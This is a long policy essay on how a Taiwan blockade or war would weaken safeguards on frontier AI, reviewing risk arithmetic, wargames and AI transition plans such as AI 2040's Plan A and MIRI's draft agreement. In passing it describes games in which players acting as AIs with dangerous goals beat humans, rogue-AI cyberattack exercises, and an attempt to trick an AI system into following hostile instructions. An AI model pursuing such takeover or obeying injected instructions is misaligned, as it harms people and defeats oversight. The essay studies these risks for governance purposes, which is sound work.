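| 10% | Chance of such a catastrophe from AI (7%) or biology (3%) | Average of forecasts by experts and superforecasters |
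| 40% | Share of that risk that anyone could reduce | Assumption |
| 75% | Share of the reducible risk that depends on international coordination | Assumption |
| 65% | Share of that part that depends on US–China cooperation | Assumption |
| 33% | Share of the cooperation that an invasion would destroy | Guess that coordination would stop for 25 of the 75 years to 2100 |

McGuire introduces the calculation with "let's make up some numbers". Only the 10% comes from published forecasts, and it hides a large disagreement. Experts put the AI risk at 12%, while superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) put it at 2%. AI accounts for about 0.45 points of McGuire's result, which would rise to 0.77 using the experts' figure alone or fall to 0.13 using the superforecasters'.

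The 33% is even less certain because it weights every year until 2100 equally. If the decisive years for AI and biological risks fell within the break, an invasion could destroy nearly all the benefit of cooperation, and the result would approach 2 points. If the break lasted only two years, the result would be about 0.05 points. The longest past suspensions lasted roughly that long, but none of them followed an invasion.

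McGuire adds 0.6 and 0.9 to get 1.5 points, but only the first number assumes that China invades. Footnote 13, which explains the 33%, doesn't include the chance of an invasion, so the 0.6 points apply only if one happens. The nuclear estimate does include that chance. McGuire multiplies a 37% chance of invasion by a 50% chance that the United States intervenes and a 5% chance that nuclear war follows, which gives 0.9%.

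If China does invade, the nuclear part should be 50% × 5%, or 2.5 points, and the total about 3.1. Before anyone knows whether China will invade, the AI and biological part should be 37% × 0.64, or 0.24 points, and the total about 1.2. McGuire compares the 1.5 points with the total risk of catastrophe this century, but the right figure for that comparison is 1.2, or about 0.8 with McGuire's own 25% chance of invasion. The correction also reduces lost cooperation's share of the added risk from two-fifths in McGuire's total to about a fifth on either consistent basis.

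The estimate covers only one safeguard, US–China contact. McGuire deliberately sets aside the direct effects of a hot war, such as hurried AI or biological weapons programmes, and doesn't estimate the effects of a blockade. One commenter objected that the estimate also omits the chip supply, and thought an invasion might make an AI agreement more likely. Another agreed that the effect on chips probably outweighs everything else, although it is unclear whether that effect would raise or lower the risk. A further reply weighed the extra time for safety work against the chance that the rebuilt industry would give China a larger share of the best chips and make the race closer.

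The commenters are probably right that chips are important. McGuire's last four factors multiply to about 6.4%, so an invasion would raise the AI risk by that fraction of its original level. If a chip shortage raised or lowered that risk by more than 6.4%, its effect would be larger than the one McGuire counted.

Doing a similar calculation for each missing safeguard and adding the results wouldn't give a reliable total. Kempkey and colleagues explain that an analyst who treats several paths to catastrophe separately will understate the total risk if the paths reinforce one another, and may count some of the risk twice if they share a cause. The five safeguard failures reinforce one another and also share a cause.

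### Four crises compared

The table rates how four kinds of crisis would affect each safeguard. The first word in each cell is the size of the effect. "Slight" means the safeguard is little more likely to fail than usual, "moderate" means it is clearly more likely to fail but would probably hold, and "severe" means it would probably fail. The second word rates the evidence as strong (a direct precedent), fair (a partial precedent or good data) or weak (mostly inference).

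The quarantine lasts several weeks, as in a German Marshall Fund (2026) scenario in which American warships escort merchant ships through without incident. The blockade lasts months, and the war involves sustained fighting between American and Chinese forces. The clash is a fatal incident in the South China Sea that ends within days.

| Safeguard | Quarantine | Blockade | War | Clash away from Taiwan |
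|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip control | Slight, fair | Severe, fair | Severe, fair | Slight, weak |
| US–China contact | Moderate, fair | Severe, fair | Severe, fair | Moderate, strong |
| Independent oversight | Slight, weak | Severe, weak | Severe, fair | Slight, weak |
| Restraint | Moderate, weak | Severe, weak | Severe, fair | Moderate, weak |
| Lab security | Moderate, weak | Severe, weak | Severe, fair | Moderate, weak |

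Economic losses rise most between a blockade and a war. The Institute for Economics and Peace estimates global losses of $2.7 trillion from a blockade and $10 trillion from a full-scale conflict, according to Vision of Humanity. The threat to the safeguards, however, grows more between a quarantine and a blockade, because most chip exports could continue during a quarantine and the labs would have less reason to change how they work.

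The 2001 aircraft collision, a direct precedent for the US–China clash, interrupted little beyond military exchanges. A new clash could still spread, and Kempkey and colleagues list the South China Sea among the places where a smaller conflict might draw in great powers. In their model, the risk of a great-power war depends on how often smaller conflicts occur, great powers join them on opposing sides, those conflicts escalate, and attempts to calm them fail. Calming a conflict usually requires contact between the two governments, and a US–China clash would damage that contact first.

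For a blockade, the evidence is weak for three of the five safeguards, so it may be wrong to assume that all five share the cause. Suppose a law guarantees evaluators access and labs have secured their weights so well that oversight and lab security each fail with chance 0.15, whether or not there is a crisis. Chip control, contact and restraint still fail with chance 0.7 in a crisis and 0.15 otherwise. With the same 0.1 chance of a crisis, the two-state formula becomes:

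P(all fail) = (0.1 × 0.7³ + 0.9 × 0.15³) × 0.15² ≈ 0.08%

When the crisis could affect all five safeguards, the chance that they all failed was about 1.7%. Protecting two of them from the crisis therefore makes total failure about 20 times less likely. But the result also depends on how well those two work in ordinary times, and a determined state could probably steal a model's weights without a crisis. If lab security had a 50% chance of failing with or without a crisis, the chance of total failure would be about 0.28%, only six times lower than 1.7%.

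A verified pause would gain much less from this protection, because it needs chip control, contact and restraint to all hold at the same time. In this example, the chance that at least one of those three fails is about 44%, however well the other two safeguards work.

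## What wargames about Taiwan and advanced AI show

No frontier AI lab has been through a blockade of Taiwan, so most claims about oversight, restraint and lab security in such a crisis rest on inference. Wargames partly make up for the lack of real cases. People play governments, armed forces or companies in an invented crisis, and a facilitator or a set of rules decides the results of their choices. Many of these games are tabletop exercises, which are mostly discussion and can take as little as two hours.

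### What a game can tell

Wargames are good for finding options that planners have overlooked. In August 2025, 25 experts spent two days at Syracuse University planning an attack on Taiwan from Beijing's side. Michaels and Williams (2025) report in *A Wargame to Take Taiwan, from China's Perspective* that most of the players had assumed China would open with a surprise strike on American forces. Once they had to plan the attack themselves, they saw little reason to draw in the United States, which might otherwise stay out. The plan they found most plausible combined missile strikes on Taiwan's military with generous terms of surrender. If Taipei accepted such terms, TSMC's factories could survive undamaged but fall under Beijing's influence. A game about ships and missiles would probably not reveal that outcome.

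Designers' assumptions can settle a result before anyone plays. Michaels and Williams point out that most American designers who want a US–China war in their game start it with a Chinese attack on American forces, because a president would otherwise find it hard to start one. Such a game can show how the fighting might go but not whether the United States would join in.

Games also cannot measure probabilities. CSIS ran its best-known Taiwan game 24 times for a January 2023 report, simulating a Chinese invasion in 2026. The invasion failed in most runs, though the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. China won when the designers had Taiwan fight alone. China's share of victories depended on the mix of assumptions the designers chose, so it cannot be used to estimate the odds in a real war. Players also know that nobody will die, and many have never held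 the jobs they are playing.

### Games about frontier AI

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about a race to build radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the games included someone working in, or training for, AI development or governance. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. Each team chooses two policy actions and divides up its research effort without knowing the other teams' choices. The facilitator then resolves all the moves together, sometimes by rolling dice.

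Taiwan came up often but rarely decided the game. In about a third of the most recent games, China's need for compute was its main reason for acting against Taiwan, and its forces seized TSMC's factories. The seizures set American and other Western companies back significantly, and sometimes helped China if it could restart production. Across the games, chip disruptions slowed AI without stopping it and left the two sides trusting each other less. The facilitators assumed that TSMC's Arizona production would start in 2026 or 2027. It started earlier, but Arizona lacks packaging, so the games may still have understated the loss.

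The invasions in the game are weak evidence of what Beijing would do. Most of the players had a strong interest in AI, and the game reduces a country's armed forces to a single "hard power" number, which can make an amphibious assault look much easier than it is. The Council on Foreign Relations had good reasons to doubt that China would invade for the factories.

The other safeguards did badly even in games without a war over Taiwan. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Teams seldom prioritized auditing the labs. Few games produced an agreement to slow AI development or pursue it jointly, and when one did, at least one party usually cheated. No team that was ready to deploy radically transformative AI held it back over safety, although the facilitator nearly always offered that choice. Some players did pause development at an earlier stage, which tended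 to improve the outcome.

In the game, a race between the two countries was enough to defeat most of the safeguards, which complicates the idea that a military crisis is the common cause to worry about. Fighting made matters worse by destroying data centres, depriving the teams of researchers and safety work, and giving them a reason to deploy in a hurry. However, Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't compare matched games with and without a Taiwan crisis, so it's unclear how much the crisis added.

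The designers also built some of the race into the rules. Companies pull ahead unless governments act early, and AI advances faster in the game than the designers expected real AI to when they wrote the rules. The three facilitators helped design the game and wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so some of the findings depend on memory.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, uses the games as evidence about real governments. It cites Intelligence Rising for the claim that the side in second place regularly enters direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do describe losing sides taking military action, but the example they give in detail is a joint cyber operation against a company's research. The games make a desperate attack by the losing side easier to imagine, and planners should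 take that possibility seriously, but the games don't show that China would launch one.

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, runs exercises in which one player acts as the AI. Two of them differ mainly in which government takes the danger seriously. In "Plan A", an American administration that is much more worried and competent than the players expect in reality leads an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. In "Optimal China", the worried and competent government is Beijing, which also finds American dominance in AI unacceptable. The AI's goals are drawn from a range that includes both safe and dangerous ones. The humans easily won "Plan A", and the AIs easily won "Optimal China".

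Even if the Chinese team made safety its priority and put all its resources into closing the compute gap, it had nothing to offer a United States that was ahead and unconcerned. Even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose Washington. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy. The public record of the two games is one player's short notes, which don't give the number of players or turns, so they are weak evidence. They do suggest that keeping US–China contact open would achieve little if the country with more compute didn't want a pause.

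At one point in "Optimal China", non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres holding much of the world's compute. This made Taiwan more important, because each month of its chip production was now a larger share of the compute that remained. As a rough illustration, if installed compute normally doubles every nine months, one month's production adds about 8%. If strikes destroyed three-quarters of the stock, the same production would add about a third to what was left. A war that spread to data centres could therefore give both sides a stronger reason to seize or destroy Taiwan's factories mid-war.

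### RAND's exercises on AI crises

RAND runs exercises called "Day After AGI", in which players act as the US president's senior security advisers and recommend a response to an AI crisis. Girven, writing for the team, reports 52 sessions drawn from nine scenarios in about a year. The two-hour sessions total more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 players per session. The stated aim is "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says RAND has since run hundreds of simulations.

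*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario with two turns. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for help. Players had to judge whether each claim was true, and many wanted the government to be better at checking such claims itself.

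Participants' advice depended heavily on what they already believed. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. There had been no fighting in the scenario, so belief in a decisive lead may be enough to threaten restraint. A blockade would probably make that belief more common, but these exercises didn't test that.

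Other RAND exercises deal with different dangers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of a scenario about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises about AI and biological threats, with 119 participants. RAND also held three sessions in Europe with 15 to 20 senior officials each, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In the first turn, criminals used a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. In the second, a competing model appeared with the same abilities and few safety limits, and anyone could download its weights. The officials then lost the influence they had had over the first model's developer. The theft and spread of a frontier model during a war could put real officials in a similar position.

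None of these scenarios centers on a fight over Taiwan. Girven mentions that players have faced "geopolitical flashpoints," so one of the unpublished scenarios may come closer.

### Taiwan games that leave AI progress out

The CSIS invasion game tracked ships, aircraft and missiles through a few weeks of war, which is too short a time for a halt in chip production to affect AI much.

The later CSIS blockade game comes closer to the subject. Its report, in a copy published by The Republic of Agora (2025), opens with a story in which Xi Jinping sends the coast guard and maritime militia to stop ships. He rejects the alternatives because economic sanctions look slow and unreliable, an invasion might end in defeat, and seizing small islands could drive Taiwan further away. Many of the 26 games led to huge battles over supply convoys, which CSIS compares with those of the Second World War. Chips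 are relevant because power shortages would close the factories that make them. CSIS designed the game to study how to keep Taiwan supplied, so it did not cover what American AI labs would do without the chips.

In 2024 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise in Taiwan on economic and cyber coercion. FDD's *Targeting Taiwan* (2024) describes 20 participants, mostly from Taiwanese banking and finance, who played senior officials in Taiwan, the United States and China. FDD's Craig Singleton played Xi Jinping and drove each round. He combined attacks on banks, communications and public confidence with limited military pressure, such as closing sea areas for missile tests so that insurers would stop covering ships. He avoided strikes that might bring the United States into the conflict.

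FDD's exercise was about Taiwan's financial system rather than its chips, but its scenario matters for AI because it could happen with little warning. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at FDD, said that he is invited to 20 to 25 wargames a year and that none of the others had covered this kind of coercion, which he considers the most likely. Chip factories could keep working through much of the coercion, and the labs might then face months of tension and hacking with no obvious moment to activate emergency plans.

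Taiwan News published a participant's account of another two-day game in Taipei, planned by a former head of Taiwan's armed forces. The American side wanted at least three aircraft carrier groups in the region and set up a secret channel to Beijing early to warn it against attacking. This supports the idea that leaders would keep some contact in a crisis, though they would use it for the crisis itself. The account doesn't mention AI or chips.

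At least one earlier American exercise focused mainly on Taiwan's high-end chips. It treated them as something nearly every industry needs, which helps in estimating economic damage but doesn't show what a frontier AI lab would do as its supply shrank.

### Games with AI as adviser or opponent

In December 2023, George Mason University tested how AI would advise the US government in a Taiwan crisis. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) reports that nine people on one committee played a military commander and deputy heads of departments, while OpenAI's GPT-4 played the same nine roles on another. In the scenario, set in 2026, an American destroyer breaks down near the Taiwan Strait and Chinese vessels surround it. The game had three turns of about 40 minutes each, and a human team playing China responded to each committee separately.

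The human committee was more aggressive than GPT-4. It threatened force, escorted merchant ships and imposed heavy sanctions, while GPT-4 mostly recommended diplomacy and defensive measures. China backed down against the humans, but it responded to GPT-4's moves by seizing the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu and preparing to invade Taiwan. GPT-4 also suggested useful steps the humans hadn't considered, such as evacuation plans, but left parts of some questions unanswered.

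A single run can't show that cautious AI advice invites attack, especially when the team playing China consisted of Americans who weren't fully separated from the human committee's discussions. GPT-4 is also far weaker than the models of 2026. By contrast, off-the-shelf models playing countries tended to escalate in a January 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, which Jaffer and Jones cite.

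The exercise tested whether AI gives good advice in a crisis. The committees could choose responses ranging from diplomacy to nuclear strikes, but had no option to ration chips, inspect a lab or resume a paused training run. Even if the AI's advice were perfect, the game would not show whether safeguards on chips, labs and training runs would hold.

CSIS held a newer exercise on 21 July 2026 with members of two US House committees. The scenario began in summer 2027, with China surrounding Taiwan and hackers preparing to attack the transport networks that American forces would need. A bipartisan group played Washington, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played Beijing. The agent had trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*.

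Over three moves, each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, and won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than the other side. Red Kraken first attacked ports on the American west coast, causing delays of three to five days. It then added attacks on shipping software and IT services. In the third move it attacked AI systems that plan and route cargo, corrupting the information people used to make decisions. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) also describes AI-assisted misinformation and an attempt to trick an AI system into following hostile instructions.

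CSIS overstates what the exercise showed about how well a trained agent can imitate Beijing, because nobody could compare the agent's moves with what Chinese leaders would have done. Red Kraken also chose its targets in response to the American defences, which helps explain why it kept finding weak points. The exercise is better evidence that AI could complicate an American deployment. None of the ten targets was an AI lab, a data centre or a chip factory, and neither side could develop a better model during play.

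### What a combined game would need

No public exercise appears to start with a conflict over Taiwan and then let labs keep developing frontier AI. The closest are Intelligence Rising, an AI game in which a Taiwan crisis happens only if the players start one, and Red Kraken, a military game. Governments may have secretly run games that combine the two.

A useful combined game would need to change four conditions from one run to the next.

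| Condition | Easier setting | Harder setting |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis timing | The blockade begins early, with several turns left to recover | It begins just before a lab decides whether to deploy its most capable model |
| AI capability | AI agents help with research but people direct it | A model can run a lab's research without people |
| Chip loss | Half of a year's new compute never arrives | None of it arrives |
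| State of talks | The incident channel works and a verification agreement is in draft | The governments have met once or twice and never used the channel |

On the earlier estimates, the two chip settings would leave installed compute at about 69% and 37% of its normal level after a year. The table sets the state of talks only at the start, because if the facilitator ended them as soon as the blockade began, the game couldn't show whether the players would have kept them going. The same applies to evaluators' access and to pauses.

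Two settings for each of four conditions make 16 combinations. Running each combination three times would take 48 games, slightly fewer than RAND held in about a year, and each setting would appear in 24 games. Suppose evaluators lost access in 17 of the 24 games with the greater chip loss and in 8 of the 24 with the smaller one. If the size of the chip loss made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. With one run of each combination, the nearest equivalent would be 6 games out of 8 against 3 out of 8, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time.

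Designers would also need games with no Taiwan crisis, to separate the effects of a blockade from those of an ordinary AI race. They could then compare how often each safeguard failed in the two kinds of game. These failure rates are the inputs to the two-state formula, though they would describe the behavior of players rather than real governments.

The teams should include lab managers, outside evaluators, allies and an intelligence service, because a game with only two governments would leave out most of the decisions about oversight and restraint. Players shouldn't always learn that someone has stolen a model. They could also receive different estimates of the American lead. At the July exercise, Representative Michael McCaul said China was three to five months behind in AI, according to Defense One, while ChinaTalk estimated six to seven months. If teams with the shorter estimate abandoned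 pauses more often, better intelligence about Chinese labs might promote restraint as much as a stricter rule would.

Finding enough qualified people would be difficult, especially people who know how Chinese officials and labs make decisions. AI agents could play many extra rounds cheaply, and designers could use them to find gaps in the rules before inviting human players. But agents may behave alike, so a thousand runs with one model could all repeat the same mistake. A cheaper first step would be to add a blockade of Taiwan to a randomly chosen half of the sessions in an existing AI exercise and leave everything else unchanged.

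## Which AI transition plans include such a crisis

Published AI transition plans could examine a war over Taiwan during which labs keep building better models, which few wargames have done. Several well-known plans mention a conflict over Taiwan, but none of the five rated below appears to cover both how an outside crisis would affect several safeguards and how to respond. Two do contain terms that would matter a great deal on the day such a crisis began.

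### Scenarios, proposals and forecasts

A scenario tells one possible story in detail. A proposal recommends what governments or labs should do, and a forecast gives the chance of an event or the date its author expects it. Leaving a war out of a scenario does less harm than leaving it out of a proposal or forecast, because scenario writers have to choose one path among many and can tell readers that they did.

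Forecasters have less freedom to leave out wars, because a date for human-level AI that claims to take everything into account should include them. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes the AI Futures Project's forecasts of this kind for never mentioning one. The omission may not change the date much. If there is a 20% chance of a crisis that delays human-level AI by a year, the average date moves by 0.2 × 12, or 2.4 months, while forecasters disagree by many years. But the average doesn't show the 20% chance that the technology would arrive during or after a war, when talks might have stopped and labs might be working in secret.

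People who propose AI agreements have the strongest reason to consider a war, because they are asking governments to rely on arrangements that must last for years. An agreement that works only in peacetime might still be worth signing, but governments would need to know which parts would still hold once fighting started.

### How nine plans treat Taiwan

The table rates plans on a five-level scale: no mention of Taiwan, Taiwan only as a fact about chips, an AI-driven crisis, an outside crisis, and an outside crisis traced through several safeguards with a response. Only the rating for the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is based on a search of the whole text for "Taiwan", "TSMC", "blockade", "invasion" and "war". The other ratings are provisional because they rest on single passages or on other writers' accounts, which can show that a plan includes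 a crisis but not that it leaves one out. Four works have no rating for the same reason.

| Work | Kind | Treatment of Taiwan | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | Scenario | AI-driven crisis | Provisional: another writer's account |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) | Proposal in the form of a scenario | Fact about chips in Plan A, AI-driven crisis in the alternative Plan B | Provisional: accounts by a contributor and others |
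| *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) | Forecast and proposal | Outside crisis, briefly | Provisional: one passage |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) | Proposal | Outside crisis, for chip supply only | Provisional: individual passages |
| MIRI's draft agreement (version 2, November 2025) | Proposal | Fact about chips, and a place outside the agreement | Text of the draft and its commentary |
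| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | Proposal | Not rated | |
| Forethought's work on the intelligence explosion (2025) | Analysis | Not rated | |
| Redwood's Plans A to D (2025) | Proposal | Not rated | |
| Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026) | Proposal | Not rated | |

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, noted in *Situational Awareness* that forecasts for human-level AI and for China's readiness to invade Taiwan both pointed to about 2027. He thought the race to build AI might end during a world war. The passage warns of an outside crisis but does not plan for one. Aschenbrenner wanted the US government to lead a national AI project, and a war would make it easier to justify but cut off many of its chips.

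*Superintelligence Strategy* goes further on chips, warning that the United States could lose its supply from Taiwan and recommending that it make more at home. However, the paper's proposal for deterrence through sabotage is about rivalry over AI, and a war over Taiwan would undermine that deterrence.

The unrated works would be vulnerable to a crisis in different ways. *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, a long period in which a crisis could occur. Researchers at Forethought, a research group in Oxford, distinguish an intelligence explosion driven by software alone from ones that also need better chips or more chip factories. (An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI research and each improvement speeds up the next.) A blockade would slow the kinds that need new hardware much more than the software-only kind. Amodei's proposal depends on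 the American lead over China, which would be harder to judge in a war.

Redwood Research's plans may be the most useful after a shock, because Ryan Greenblatt wrote them for different levels of political will to reduce the danger from misaligned AI, so people following them would have some idea of what to do if that will changed. Plan A assumes a strong international agreement. Plan B assumes a concerned American government without one, Plan C a leading company willing to use up its lead working on safety, and Plan D a small group of concerned people inside a company that isn't willing. A blockade might move the world from Plan A's conditions to Plan B's in a week, and wartime pressure for speed might then move it to Plan C's or D's.

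### Why China considers a move in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes a race between OpenBrain, a fictional American lab, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival, that accelerates sharply during 2027. According to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, Chinese leaders in this scenario consider blockading or invading Taiwan only in response to the American advantage in compute.

Leaders would go to war over a compute gap only if they believed AI would decide which country dominates, so such a crisis can't come years before they believe this. Both governments would already be watching the labs closely, and anyone negotiating an end to the crisis would know that chips were the main subject. A war that started for other reasons might begin while leaders still thought of chips mainly as a trade issue.

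*AI 2027* reasonably left out an outside war, because the events it describes were so close when it was published in April 2025. The older forecast reported by McGuire and Ottinger implies a 4.5% chance of an invasion each year, or about 12% from then to the end of 2027. Leaving out a war would be much harder to defend in a story that lasted until 2040.

Some readers have tried to add the war to the scenario themselves. The forum post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* estimates the compute available to OpenBrain if Taiwan is destroyed in March 2026 or in November 2026. It assumes that world compute production grows 2.25-fold a year and that AI's share of it grows 1.5-fold. AI compute production would then grow about 3.4-fold a year and be 2.25 times higher in November than in March. Both dates have passed without an invasion, but the calculation shows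 how much an eight-month delay can matter. In a comment on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a reader asked for the scenario's compute forecast to be revised to allow for the loss of Taiwan.

### Testing the reversible deal in *AI 2040*

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor who gives only personal opinions, describes the deal behind the delay. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips and move nearly all existing chips, of which they expect to find 98.5%, into data centres that both can audit. AI then advances under a shared ceiling, pauses in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant people, and spends years helping to work out how to make more powerful AI safe.

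Neither side has to trust the other, because the deal is meant to be reversible. If the deal breaks down, each country can destroy the compute the other has added since it took effect. Each might hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or build its own new ones where the other could destroy them without killing anyone. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this "mutually assured compute destruction" and a version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

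If China blockaded Taiwan in 2033 for reasons unrelated to AI, the deal would immediately lose one of its foundations, joint control of new chips. That control depends partly on TSMC, and a blockade would let China, one of the deal's two partners, decide alone what left TSMC's Taiwanese factories. Astral Codex Ten says the relevant factories are in the United States, China or client states "on very short leashes", but Taiwan's government might object to Chinese auditors in its most important industry. Friedman similarly objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats Taiwan and other third parties as side issues when they are central to the problem.

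A blockade would also change the effect of using the kill switches. In a dispute about AI, they would take away what a country had gained by cheating. During a blockade, the data centres they shut down would be running military logistics, cyber defence and much of the economy, so using them would be a devastating attack. Each side would fear that the other might do it first. If retaliation were certain, both might hold back. But a government preparing for war could try to disconnect the switches on its own data centres, and the deal would depend on inspectors noticing in time.

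Designers could make the chips stop automatically unless both governments regularly renewed their permission. This would be the safest arrangement for AI, since a breakdown in contact would halt the most powerful systems without a decision by anyone. But it would also make a quarrel over shipping an economic disaster for both countries. In Plan A, the government pays every citizen a dividend tied to compute. The dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for a steep fall in prices. Even if the real gains were a small fraction of that, both governments would have a strong reason to build a way to bypass the automatic shutoff in advance.

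Third-country data centres have a different weakness. In a war over Taiwan, China could cut off or occupy the American site in Mongolia, which borders only China and Russia, and Canada, a US ally and neighbour, could seize the Chinese site on its territory. The rival's kill switch wouldn't help, because the rival's side would have the valuable chips and wouldn't want to destroy them. Each owner would need its own kill switch and the will to use it.

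Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if the deal broke down and nobody had destroyed the new compute, the resulting intelligence explosion could be much faster than the one the deal had prevented. The deal pauses software progress from about 2030 but lets compute keep growing, by about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. After a breakdown in 2033, each side could therefore restart software research with far more hardware than it had before the deal. A breakdown in 2040 would be worse, because total compute would be about 10,000 times the original amount.

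Even if both sides destroyed all their new compute, they would be at war and back on the brink of an intelligence explosion, because Plan A pauses software at that point. Hidden chips would also matter more. If one side had concealed chips equal to 1.5% of the original stock, they would make up only 0.015% of a stock 100 times larger, but 1.5% again once the new chips were destroyed.

A crisis in the deal's first years could come before the switches exist. According to Friedman, the project acknowledges in its assessment that many of the necessary verification systems don't exist yet, but its story moves from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. A war during those years would leave two governments with partial lists of each other's chips, which might help them choose targets.

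The deal's supporters can fairly reply that it might make war less likely, because it would assure China of a tie in a race it is losing and remove the motive for attack in *AI 2027*. It would do less about Beijing's claim to Taiwan, which is much older than the AI race. Supporters can also fairly reply that the deal's designers expect it to be fragile. Astral Codex Ten ranks a breakdown as the biggest risk of going too slowly and cites New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 during the war in Ukraine. A Taiwan war would be the same kind of outside shock.

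Plan A aims to finish the work within a decade or two, before the deal collapses. Finishing sooner leaves fewer years in which a war could break out, but it requires a rapid increase in compute, which makes a breakdown more dangerous in each of those years. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls the deal a stalemate with no procedures for making decisions. An outside war would make such procedures necessary immediately, because somebody would have to decide whether a blockade counts as a breakdown of the deal. Writing under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the scenario's authors calls Plan S, which would hold AI back for longer, a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

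The project's Plan B does include a Taiwan crisis. In that shorter scenario, the United States tries to beat China to advanced AI, and the two countries move from cyberattacks to physical sabotage amid warnings of a blockade. By 2031, the president has to choose between handing control to AI systems and going to war. But the crisis again grows out of the AI race, so it doesn't test whether a working agreement could survive a war about something else.

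### What MIRI's agreement would do in a war

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is stricter than Plan A. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, a limit slightly below what some leading models of 2025 needed, and require approval for runs above 10²². Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities. The United States and China would form the executive council, which could act only if both agreed.

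MIRI's commentary on its draft describes Taiwan as the maker of most AI chips and as a government that could not easily sign. Taiwan isn't a party to the main nuclear treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and MIRI suggests copying this approach. This deals with Taiwan's legal status more carefully than Astral Codex Ten's account of Plan A does. But the draft does not discuss a blockade or invasion of the island.

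A party may withdraw if "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Agreement" have put its supreme interests at risk. A war over Taiwan's sovereignty might not qualify, although a government could argue that the loss of chip factories does. A withdrawing party must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After it leaves, other countries could still use force if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

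These terms suit a government that has lost faith in the agreement better than one involved in a blockade. The fighting could be over before the notice period ended, and no country at war would dismantle its best computers to satisfy its enemy. A country at war would be more likely to stop cooperating without withdrawing, as Russia did with New START. Russia said it would still keep to that treaty's limits on deployed weapons, but a similar promise about AI would not reassure anyone without inspections.

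Some verification under the draft would stop, and some would become stricter. Both the United States and China must agree to a surprise inspection, so either could block it. A country that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, which seems optimistic given how often crisis calls have gone unanswered. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would continue their own monitoring. The draft forbids interference with satellites used for this, but they might also be military targets in a war.

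Other clauses would stop risky work by default. American and Chinese inspectors must both be present and approve in writing before a medium-sized training run starts, so if they left because of a blockade, no such run could legally begin. Chips that inspectors can't adequately monitor must be switched off, and factories that nobody can monitor must stop making AI chips. These defaults are a strength because losing contact would trigger more restraint on paper. Compliance would still depend on the governments, since the chips would remain on their territory.

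Under the factory rule, Taiwan's plants would have to stop producing AI chips if Chinese ships kept inspectors off the island, even if the plants had enough power and materials. Beijing could therefore use the agreement to halt Taiwan's most valuable industry without firing a shot. The executive council could grant an exception only with Beijing's consent.

Enforcement may be the most dangerous part in a war. If a country has credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence, the draft allows cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes as a last resort. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured strike or treat it as aggression. The attacker may not use the strike as a pretext for taking territory or pursuing wider military aims, and must state publicly which AI activities and assets it is targeting and under what conditions it will stop. These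 rules might work well against a small country with a secret data centre, but during a war over Taiwan, each side would assume that the other's strike on its computers had a military purpose. The council couldn't rule on whether it did unless the attacker agreed.

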